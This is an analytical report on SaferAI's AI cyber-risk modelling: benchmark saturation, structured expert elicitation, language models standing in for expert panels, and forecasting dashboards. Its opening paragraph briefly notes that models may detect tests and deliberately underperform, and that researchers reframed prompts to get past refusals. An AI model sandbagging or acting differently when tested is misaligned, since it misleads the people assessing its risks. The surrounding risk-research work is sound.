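Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. Stanford CRFM found that some models refused the tasks, so it told them they were experts assessing a system's vulnerabilities. With Codex CLI, o3 still refused 14.1% of the time on BountyBench. Refusals lower the score, whereas SaferAI's scenarios assume that attackers have already got around such safeguards. A model that recognises a test could in principle also underperform deliberately, which both benchmarks would score as failure.

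### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

Cybench no longer meets SaferAI's first criterion. *Section 3*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists single-attempt success rates on 35 of the tasks: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Models went from solving about half of the benchmark to solving all of it in the five months between Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025, 55%) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

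Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the most capable models. It still used the benchmark in its system card for Opus 4.5, but Cybench is not among the five cyber capability evaluations Anthropic reports for Opus 5, which was released in July 2026.

BountyBench is not among those five either, and its current position is harder to establish because the 12.5% score dates from May 2025 and is almost certainly out of date. The Patch tasks were already close to saturation then, with a best score of 90%, while the best Exploit score was 67.5%.

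Once a benchmark is saturated, the mapping gives every new model the same risk estimate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both at the top Cybench level. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. If the experts' estimates for the top level were right for Opus 4.6, they are probably too low for Mythos Preview.

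The distortion is uneven because SaferAI's risk models use both benchmarks. Factors tied to BountyBench can keep rising after those tied to Cybench have stopped. A reader could then conclude that newer AI models help attackers only with the BountyBench steps, when the Cybench factors stopped rising only because that benchmark can't measure further improvement.

### Possible replacements

The simplest solution is a harder benchmark of the same kind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were hard to tell apart on several older benchmarks because both scored near the maximum. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, helped show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Either could replace Cybench for steps that involve exploiting a flaw. But they may not stay useful much longer than Cybench did, and each replacement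 requires a new ranking and another round of expert estimates.

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must get through to reach a final objective, so it tests more of an attack at once. The AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones has 32 milestones, and McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview completed most of the milestones on average and was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish.

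Ranges suit SaferAI's scenarios well because many of the attackers have to move through a network. The milestones also give an order of progress, so nobody needs to ask a language model which step is harder. But a model that gets stuck halfway can't be tested on the later steps, and a single range, like an attack tree, can't represent every victim. Mythos Preview has already finished both ranges, so they may soon be saturated too.

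The institute also measures cyber ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On Cybench, for example, Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly all tasks under 21 minutes and half of those between 21 and 90 minutes, so its horizon for a 50% success rate was probably in or near that second range. Its horizon for SaferAI's nine-in-ten standard would be shorter.

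A time horizon has no fixed maximum, and testers can add longer tasks without starting a new scale, so experts' estimates for "eight-hour tasks" could outlast any single benchmark. But people must complete those long tasks first, which is expensive, and their times will be noisy for the same reasons as First Solve Times. Experts can also learn little from a number of hours about which skills the model has. They would probably still need to see a few actual tasks at each level before judging how such a model would help a ransomware gang.

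## Asking experts what each capability level would change

Once a benchmark has about five capability levels, experts can estimate how each level would affect each risk factor. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest asking how likely a cybercrime group would be to succeed in developing a certain type of malware if it had full access to an AI model and a given task was the hardest the model could solve. The expert answers for one task, then for a harder one. The answers across all levels show how the expert thinks that factor will change as models improve.

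The expert has to judge a model's overall ability from one task, by considering what else it could probably do if it reliably solved that task and all the easier ones. To estimate a probability, the expert then considers which defences would still hold against an attacker with such a model. To estimate damage, the expert has to include the effect of help the attacker got at earlier steps, which might, for example, lead to a larger ransom.

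People make predictable mistakes with such questions. They tend to be overconfident and to anchor, which means staying too close to a number they have just seen. In a group, they may also agree with one another too readily. Structured procedures exist to limit these errors.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and researchers later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

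1. Investigate: the experts study the questions, clear up what they mean, and privately give a first set of estimates.
2. Discuss: they see how their estimates compare with those of the others, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and reasoning.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final set of estimates.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

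IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The discussion lets experts find out whether they have read the question differently, share evidence and test each other's arguments. They do not have to reach agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to rank emerging issues, and also kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure.

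Some of the evidence for IDEA comes from questions whose answers later became known. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish on one reef. The pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first.

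This is a good reason to use the procedure, but it doesn't show that experts can answer SaferAI's questions accurately. Monitoring programmes on the reef supplied the true values soon afterwards, whereas nobody will ever measure how often a criminal group succeeds with a hypothetical model that solves one security puzzle and fails at the next.

### Four answers to one question

For each question, the expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between those bounds. Suppose the question is how many criminal groups would carry out a certain attack if they had a certain model. An expert might give a range of 180 to 400, a best guess of 240, and 80% confidence in the range. If this expert judges their own uncertainty well, about eight in ten of their 80% ranges will contain the true value.

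Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for the bounds first, which makes experts consider evidence for fairly extreme values instead of starting from a best guess and building a narrow range around it. Asking for "plausible" bounds discourages useless ranges such as 0% to 100%. Hemming and colleagues also suggest accepting only confidence levels of 50% or more, since a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside their own range, which people rarely believe. SaferAI's papers list the best guess first. If the experts also filled it in first, they lost some of the protection against anchoring.

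Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth number when experts estimate the probability of a single event, because it is hard for people to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. SaferAI keeps it for probabilities too. That makes sense if "probability of success" means the share of many similar attacks that succeed, because an expert can be more or less sure of the true share. For a one-off event, such as the first attack of its kind, the three-number version seems to fit better.

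The analyst also has to decide whether a "best guess" means the mean, the median or the most likely value. IDEA leaves this open, and SaferAI treats it as the most likely value. For a quantity such as damage, where a few attacks may cost far more than the rest, the most likely value can be well below the mean.

### Choosing and preparing the panel

The panel needs people who understand both AI and the attack in question, and there aren't many. SaferAI invited 20 experts to its Cybench pilot, and 11 accepted. For its later cyber study, it approached 43 and recruited nine. Specialists who already think AI is changing cybercrime may be more willing to take part, so these panels could lean towards high estimates.

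Hemming and colleagues report that in many fields, years of experience and peer recommendations are unrelated to how well someone estimates under uncertainty. One person sometimes estimates better than the group, but it is rarely possible to tell in advance who that will be. A good estimator must know the subject, apply that knowledge to unfamiliar circumstances and express the result in numbers. A malware analyst may know the subject very well but have no practice at expressing judgements in numbers.

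SaferAI therefore gives its experts advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises, which let them compare their stated confidence with how often they are right. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, lead the discussion and question the experts' reasoning. The same panel estimates every factor in a scenario, because thinking about one step helps with the others.

In their IDEA guide, Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until after the first round, so that people start from their own reasoning. SaferAI instead gives its experts baselines, incident reports and historical rates from the beginning. Experts can hardly estimate a change without a baseline, but an error in the baseline will probably carry over into their estimates.

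### Equal weights or earned weights

SaferAI gives every expert the same weight. The main alternative is Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes these as questions closely related to the real ones, with answers that the study team knows or will learn during the study. Experts usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The outer two values form a 90% range.

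Each expert gets two scores. The statistical accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study of food poisoning, weighted each expert by the product of the two scores, gave no weight to experts below an accuracy cutoff, and scaled the remaining weights to add up to one.

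For example, suppose two experts answer ten test questions. One expert's 90% ranges contain nine of the true values. The other's ranges are half as wide but contain only five. A well-calibrated expert would miss five or more only about one time in 600, so the second expert's accuracy score is close to zero and the narrow ranges can't make up for it. (The full calculation also uses the middle value.)

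Weighting experts by their performance on test questions prevents a confident but unreliable expert from having as much influence as a careful one. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which such weights improved the group's judgement further. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal test question has an answer that is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. Next quarter's total ransom payments would qualify, as would the result of an unpublished uplift study. But someone who predicts ransom payments well may still be poor at judging how much a model would help criminals from its ability to solve a security puzzle.

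With a small panel, earned weights can also give one or two people nearly all the influence. The analysts in the food poisoning study also calculated their results with equal weights for comparison. SaferAI could do the same, and a large difference between the two results would show that the estimate depends heavily on how the experts are weighted.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried its approach in a small pilot, which Murray and colleagues published in March 2025. In the scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malware, and moves through the network to steal data or money or demand a ransom. The experts estimated only the probability that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware. They were to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to the AI model.

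Professional forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25% without AI, and the experts received that figure as the baseline. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts then estimated what the probability would be if that task were the hardest the model could solve. The tasks' First Solve Times ranged from 7 to 330 minutes. The easiest involves analysing a malicious script, and the hardest involves getting past a firewall that protects a web application.

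The two-hour workshop took place online. Murray and colleagues split the participants into two groups, A and B, so that everyone could contribute, and separated people from the same organisation. For each 15-minute task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down a first estimate, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise. They gave a single percentage each time, without a range.

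Murray and colleagues report that the models of the time would raise the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Models have since solved the whole benchmark, so the higher range now applies.

These figures come from very few people. Nine experts attended, but two left after the first hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of the remaining seven for misunderstanding the question. The published table lists answers from seven experts, two of whom have no entries after the second task. Those two are probably the ones who left early, which would mean the excluded experts aren't in the table, but Murray and colleagues don't identify either pair. The table has only five answers for each of the three hardest tasks, three from group A and two from group B.

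The averages below use the final estimates of the five experts who have an answer for every task:

| Hardest task the model solves | First Solve Time | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 41.7% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% |
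| Frog WAF | 330 min | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% |

Including the two experts who stopped after the second task changes the first two overall averages only slightly, to 27.7% and 35.6%.

For the fourth task, the members of group A answered 60%, 55% and 60%, and both members of group B answered 33%, so the average of 48% matches neither group. For the hardest task, the answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, and none falls within the reported range of 40–65%. Because the risk equation multiplies its factors, group B's answer would raise the expected loss by about half, while group A's would nearly triple it.

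The average also barely changes between the second and third tasks, although the First Solve Time almost triples. Two members of group A lowered their estimates. One explained that Unbreakable seemed more tedious than creative, and that a model able to solve Network Tools might be more useful for malware. But if Unbreakable is the hardest task a model can solve, it should be able to solve Network Tools too. These experts seem to have judged the task itself rather than the model it represented. They may still have been right that Unbreakable is easier, in which case First Solve Time put the two tasks in the wrong order.

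### Five people, perhaps two opinions

The discussions may have helped create the gap between the groups. In their first private estimates for the easiest task, six of the seven experts in the table answered between 25% and 35%. In their first estimates for the second task, made after one five-minute discussion, all four members of group A estimated higher than all three members of group B. If the discussion had made no difference and the groups were a random split, a separation this complete would occur only about one time in 17.

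Some experts' changes also suggest that their colleagues influenced them. For the fourth task, one member of group A started at 40%, not far from the 35% and 32% in group B, but moved to 55% after a discussion with colleagues who had answered 55% and 60%. One expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

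This isn't necessarily a fault, since people should change their minds when they hear a good argument. But each group heard mainly its own arguments, so the five answers may be closer to two independent opinions. SaferAI could have had the groups exchange their reasoning before the final estimates. Any remaining disagreement would then have been harder to attribute to who happened to be in which group.

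### What the groups disagreed about

Group A argued that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves difficult technical problems would give them what they most lack. The group also thought the harder tasks were fairly realistic. In Frog WAF, for example, the attacker faces a kind of firewall that many companies use, can't see the source code, and has to work across several programming languages. In the group's view, a model that can get around such restrictions can probably also help malware avoid detection.

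Group B replied that a security puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many problems that depend on each other. A model could do very well on the puzzles and still leave the attacker stuck on another part of the work. The group also said that few people know how to build an effective system around a language model, so a criminal group might gain little from a model that performs well in a test.

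An invented example shows how both views could be reasonable. Suppose successful malware requires solving five separate problems, and the attacker has a 76% chance of solving each. The overall chance of success is then about 25%, the same as the baseline. If AI guarantees success on one of the five problems, the overall chance rises only to 33%, which is what group B answered for the fourth task. If AI guarantees success on three, the chance rises to 58%, and with four it reaches 76%. The two groups could therefore agree about the puzzle and still disagree about how many of the attacker's other problems the same model would solve.

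This is an example of the inference gap. Both groups saw the same task, but the experts had to judge for themselves what else the model could do and what criminals would achieve with it against a defended company.

Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help, and that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter for real use. They recommend tests that are closer to the harm, such as uplift studies, and combinations of tests with different weaknesses. They also want researchers to study why experts disagree about a test's validity. This seems right, and an elicitation could start by asking experts directly how many of an attacker's problems a model would solve. Their answers would at least show which outside evidence, such as incidents or experiments, could resolve the disagreement.

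The pilot does not justify Murray and colleagues' further suggestion to treat group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound, because nothing in it rules out that the model would help even less than group B thought. The group's estimates are also harder to assess because only one of the two members who answered every question gave written reasons, and only for the last three tasks.

### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

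For the cyber report, SaferAI ran a longer study with nine experts on scenario 5, the ransomware attack on a small or medium company. In each of two rounds, every expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five capability levels. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of the four numbers and a written reason, so each expert had to supply 200 numbers per round. The experts worked in their own time and met for an online workshop between the rounds.

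Much of the disagreement in the workshop, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, was about criminals and their victims. When discussing the number of attackers, some experts argued that technical skill isn't the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation. The gang LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work independently, using old, freely available ransomware code. Sceptics answered that victims pay well-known gangs because they take their threats seriously.

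Experts also disagreed about what an average means. Some thought AI would mostly help weaker groups, which would raise the average success rate. But weaker groups may carry out few of the attacks. Suppose 90% of groups make only 20% of the attempts, and AI raises their success rate by 20 percentage points while the other groups gain nothing. The average per group rises by 18 points, but the average per attempt rises by only four. The risk equation uses the average per attempt, so the question should specify that average.

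The experts were especially divided over whether a model that is good at coding would also help to get a ransom paid. Earlier models that were good at coding were usually good at negotiating too, because both skills came mostly from the same general training. Some experts argued that newer training methods can improve technical skills without improving writing nearly as much. Others thought that payment depends largely on company policy, or that professional negotiators would outdo the AI. Many found it hard to draw any conclusion about ransom payment from the benchmark.

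The estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because nobody knows what very capable models would do to cybercrime, but Murray and colleagues point out that it could also be because probabilities can't exceed 100%. The baseline probability of getting into the company's system was 60%, so even perfect AI help could raise it by no more than two thirds. The number of gangs has no such limit, and an expert can easily imagine it doubling or tripling.

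Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the rest of the panel. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's range was and how far the best guess was from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means the expert gave wider ranges when further from the others, and one near 0 means there was no such pattern. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

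A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to give a narrow range far from the average. The measure also ignores the confidence level attached to each range, so an expert who is 60% sure of a narrow range may be no more confident overall than one who is 95% sure of a wide range. It is probably best to use the measure to choose whom to question further, not to correct anyone's estimates.

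### Signs that something went wrong

Ambiguous wording caused trouble in the pilot. Participants asked whether the model could solve the task once or reliably, and whether it needed several attempts. They also asked how well the company defended itself and how much time the criminals had. One expert first answered 75% for the easiest task, three times the baseline, then 30% after the discussion, so they may have misread the question. An answer far from all the others is a useful warning sign of such misreadings. The misunderstandings that led to the two exclusions emerged only in conversations after the workshop. SaferAI's later nine-in-ten rule removes one of the ambiguities.

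The order of the tasks can also affect the answers. The pilot's experts saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. This effect is hard to detect because the estimates should rise anyway if better models give attackers more help. In the nine-expert study, participants saw all the task descriptions at once, which Murray and colleagues suspect may also have encouraged steadily rising answers. An analyst could test for order effects by varying the task order between experts, though with nine people the comparison would be rough.

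One of the nine experts put one factor with AI at only a third of its baseline value, which assumes no AI. The expert may have overlooked the baseline or thought it was far too high. The latter would be a legitimate opinion, but the model would then record a disagreement about crime without AI as a large reduction caused by AI. Analysts could catch both cases by having the form require an explanation for any answer below the baseline. They could also ask each expert for their own baseline and measure the change from there.

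Another expert gave the same answer for a factor at all five levels. The expert may have been tired, or may have believed that AI makes no difference to that factor, as some argued about ransom payments. The expert's written reasons, if there are any, should help show which explanation is right.

Fatigue is a serious risk with so many questions. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 in a day of face-to-face work, and they allow two to six weeks for a full elicitation with at most 20 to 30. SaferAI asked its experts 50, even after leaving out any probability with a baseline of at least 85%, which AI could hardly raise further. It let the experts spread the work over a longer period, but Murray and colleagues estimate that a single risk model can still take an expert up to a month of part-time work. For that reason, only scenario 5 of the nine has estimates from human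 experts, and SaferAI used language models for the other eight.

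## Using language models in place of human experts

Repeating the nine-person ransomware study for all nine scenarios would take about 4,000 estimates per round, at 50 estimates per expert and assuming the other scenarios also have around ten risk factors. Some industries have paid for work on that scale. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants that involved several hundred experts over multiple years. But AI models change faster than nuclear plants, and a model can be out of date before a panel has finished discussing it.

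SaferAI therefore experimented with *LLM estimators*, language models prompted to give the estimates normally asked of human experts. Jackson and colleagues say these could replace or supplement human experts. In eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios they replaced the experts, although one cybersecurity specialist reviewed all their figures for implausible values.

### Five profiles of one model

Murray and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary security experts for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play. Lorenz and Fritz adapted these profiles for their own tests. Their set consists of a defender with ten years of experience, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

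Each prompt contains one profile, the baseline for one risk factor, and a benchmark task. The model first breaks the task into steps and judges their difficulty. It then reasons about what an AI system skilled enough to solve the task could do, and gives a first estimate of the risk factor. It considers the range around this estimate and what that range would imply, then gives its final numbers. The analysts give the five profiles equal weight.

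The profiles produce their estimates without discussion. SaferAI tried combining the estimates and running a second round, but this did not significantly change their quality. A second round usually does change the quality of a human panel's estimates, probably because the panelists know different things. Five profiles of one model all draw on the same training, so sharing their estimates adds little new information.

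To measure how much the profiles matter, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware elicitation with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, each playing five experts. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so this is not a fully independent check.) In the first round, estimates from different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same profile on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the simulated experts received a summary of the group's answers, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In a separate test based on the Cybench pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average by only two or three points.

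This matters because averaging reduces error only to the extent that the estimators make different errors. If the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimators is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented but plausible ρ of 0.8, five profiles are worth about 1.2 independent experts, and fifty profiles would still be worth only 1.2. Human experts' errors are correlated too, as the two groups in the Cybench pilot suggest, but people at least differ in what they have read and done.

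Using several models should help more than adding profiles, though different models can also share an error. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a well-known expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both estimated about 65 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. The agreement between the two models doesn't show whether they or the humans are wrong.

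### The same ransomware attack, with and without people

SaferAI also ran its LLM estimators on scenario 5, which allowed a comparison with the nine experts. The estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. The experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the LLM estimate.

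The match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because both panels started from the same baselines and probabilities can't exceed 100%. Adding a few percentage points to every baseline, without reading the task, might also have come fairly close to the human experts' estimates. Comparing the language model with this simple rule would show how much the model contributed.

The risk equation multiplies its factors, so differences in individual estimates can compound into a large gap in the total. If the LLM estimators are 70% lower on two quantities and agree on everything else, their total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human one. The size of the gap also depends on which average is used. SaferAI compared means, and the human mean is so high that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes fall below it. A few very high estimates must be raising the mean, so a comparison of medians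 would probably show a smaller gap.

Murray and colleagues conclude that totals based on LLM estimators may be systematically too low. In their earlier experiments, the LLM estimates had also tended to agree with those of the more conservative human experts. But low estimates don't seem to be a general property of language models. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study, Opus 4.1 gave higher numbers of attackers and attempts than the humans at the upper capability levels, and GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human figures. Multiplying every LLM estimate by a fixed number therefore can't correct the bias, because the direction of the error may change from one model to the next.

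### A misread ransom

In one disagreement, both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels put the ransom below its value without AI, which would mean that AI makes extortion less profitable. This happened because four of the five profiles in each panel started from the wrong average. The question was about the average payment among victims who pay, which the briefing sheet listed as $550,000. Those profiles had multiplied this by the 30% of victims who pay and started from $165,000, the average over all victims.

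Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median and rose to 1.7 times that median at the highest level.

The mistaken starting point of $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, and 70% is also the largest gap SaferAI found for quantities. This could be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different model and prompt. But if its estimators made the same mistake, the error alone would make their total more than three times too low, and the gap would not show whether language models are inherently cautious.

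The episode also shows that the main practical advantage of LLM estimators is that an analyst can change one thing and ask again. Nine specialists would have to be available a second time, and they would remember their first answers. In the sea-level study, Lorenz and Fritz added measurements published after the original panel had met, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%.

The written reasons helped to find the misreading, but they are generally a poor guide to how high or low an estimate is. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons from all three panels, human and artificial, by 11 patterns of argument, such as pointing to a technical limit or starting from the baseline. Once they had accounted for differences between panels and questions, these patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates.

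### Ranges that are too narrow and steps that go down

SaferAI's LLM estimators also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues say the estimators may genuinely agree, or their profiles may be too similar. The second explanation seems more likely, because the profiles had little effect on the answers in Lorenz and Fritz's tests.

The human experts' totals also had longer upper tails at higher capability levels, but the LLM estimators' totals did not. A decision-maker who looked only at the LLM estimators' ranges could conclude that the effects of a much more capable model are about as predictable as those of a current one.

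A narrow range can lower the estimated risk even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline for the damage per attack has a most likely value of $200,000 and a range from $100,000 to $1.5 million. SaferAI's formula for the mean is a weighted average that counts the most likely value four times and each end of the range once. If the ends are absolute limits, the mean is $400,000. An LLM estimator that expects AI to give attackers no help might repeat the $200,000 but give a range of $150,000 to $250,000. The mean is then $200,000, so AI appears to halve the damage. Murray and colleagues saw this happen with very lopsided baselines, and it partly explains why some of their nine risk models show less risk with AI than without it.

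The LLM estimators also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt says that an AI able to solve the harder task can solve both. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimators may have judged how relevant the task was to the attack step instead of how capable an AI must be to solve it. Some people in the Cybench pilot seem to have done something similar. The tasks may also have been ranked in the wrong order of difficulty. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily with task difficulty, perhaps only because they had seen all the tasks at once.

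### What can be tested without a true value

Nobody knows the true effect of a hypothetical AI on a ransomware gang, so Lorenz and Fritz tested LLM panels on similar questions with known answers. They took published results from Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, removed one result, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the average of the remaining results would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

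On BountyBench, some of that correlation comes from knowing that repairing a flaw is easier than finding one. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71. The panels' ranges were also unreliable and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals, but a risk simulation needs calibrated ranges.

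A second test checked whether the panels used the evidence they had. With the names of the AI systems and the benchmark hidden, estimates for Cybench and CyberGym were no better than noise. With full information, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92, and most of the improvement came from the names of the systems. A sound estimator should behave this way, because without names little distinguished the missing system from the others. But SaferAI's questions concern an imaginary AI with no name or reputation, so the estimator cannot use the information that helped most here.

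Both tests also leave out the inference gap. They show that a language model can predict one benchmark score from others, but a risk model requires an estimate of what a benchmark score means for crime. An estimator could be excellent at predicting scores and still be poor at estimating their implications for crime.

Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human experts as supporting evidence, not proof. When they repeated the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1 was on average 5 points away from group A, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points away from group B. The groups had disagreed about whether skill at security puzzles carries over to real malware, and GPT-5.1's answers don't show which group was right. Opus 4.1 was further from group A, by 12.8 points, and its estimates were higher.

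Agreement between language models and experts is also weaker evidence that their estimates are correct when both rely on the same material. Language models learn from the threat reports that security specialists write and read, so a mistaken belief common in the profession will probably appear in both sets of estimates. Close agreement can't show that either set is correct, but it does show that a language model can roughly stand in for a particular panel, which is useful if that panel is worth imitating.

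### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) uses language models much more directly. For its public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the institute asks models how likely a catastrophe is, without using attack steps or risk factors. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

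The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, and allows only one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the project page, each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. AIRO runs every week and publishes the median of the four forecasts, which limits the influence of any one extreme answer.

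The institute also put similar questions to a panel of human experts in May and June 2026:

| By the end of | AI-caused catastrophe: models | AI-caused catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: models | Any catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Here the language models are more pessimistic than the human experts, which is the opposite of SaferAI's result. Nearly all of the difference for 2050 concerns AI. The models' estimates also differ from each other. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, slightly below the human experts, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Because the models can find published expert forecasts on the web, even close agreement with the experts would not be independent confirmation.

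AIRO links risk to capability through the Epoch index. Each model forecasts the best score that any AI will have in six months, then repeats its risk forecasts assuming higher and lower scores. On 10 September, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

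This factor does not estimate how much harm the extra capability would cause, because a surprisingly high score in March would also be a sign of faster research or heavier investment, which the forecasts for 2030 presumably take into account. SaferAI asks what attackers would achieve with a model at a given level, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before a release. Its estimates are also easier to dispute, because critics can object to one step of the attack, whereas AIRO gives them only a probability and a short explanation.

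### Good forecasts of ordinary events

The Forecasting Research Institute cites ForecastBench, its own benchmark for comparing human and AI forecasts, as a reason to trust AIRO. It reports that a model matched superforecasters on the benchmark in July 2026. This is evidence that language models can forecast well, but Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench has not yet targeted the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

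It is also hard to check a forecaster's probabilities for rare events against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a probability of 0.47%, and another gives each 0.05%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 62% if the first is right and 95% if the second is. A record with no disasters would therefore do little to show which is right, although their forecasts differ by a factor of nine. Rejecting the higher figure at the usual 5% level would take about 640 such questions without a disaster. A forecaster can do very well on questions with probabilities of 20% or 70% and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare events.

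AIRO also forecasts the total harm from AI-related cyber incidents, epidemics and misalignment incidents, with horizons as short as six months. But its severity thresholds can be very high, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so most early answers will probably be "no". Forecasts of smaller losses would give a more useful track record sooner, because some of those losses would occur.

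## Combining the estimates into a figure for total risk

Once the experts or language models have estimated every risk factor at every capability level, the analyst has to turn their answers into an annual loss. The arithmetic is easy if each answer is a single number. Most of the difficulty comes from the ranges around the numbers and from how the factors affect one another.

### A calculation by hand

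In a hypothetical ransomware scenario, gangs have to get into a company's network, run malicious code there, and encrypt enough files to force a payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 4 | 5 | × 1.25 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | × 1.1 |
| Chance of running the code | 50% | 55% | × 1.1 |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
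| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected loss per year | $4.8 million | $12.0 million | × 2.5 |

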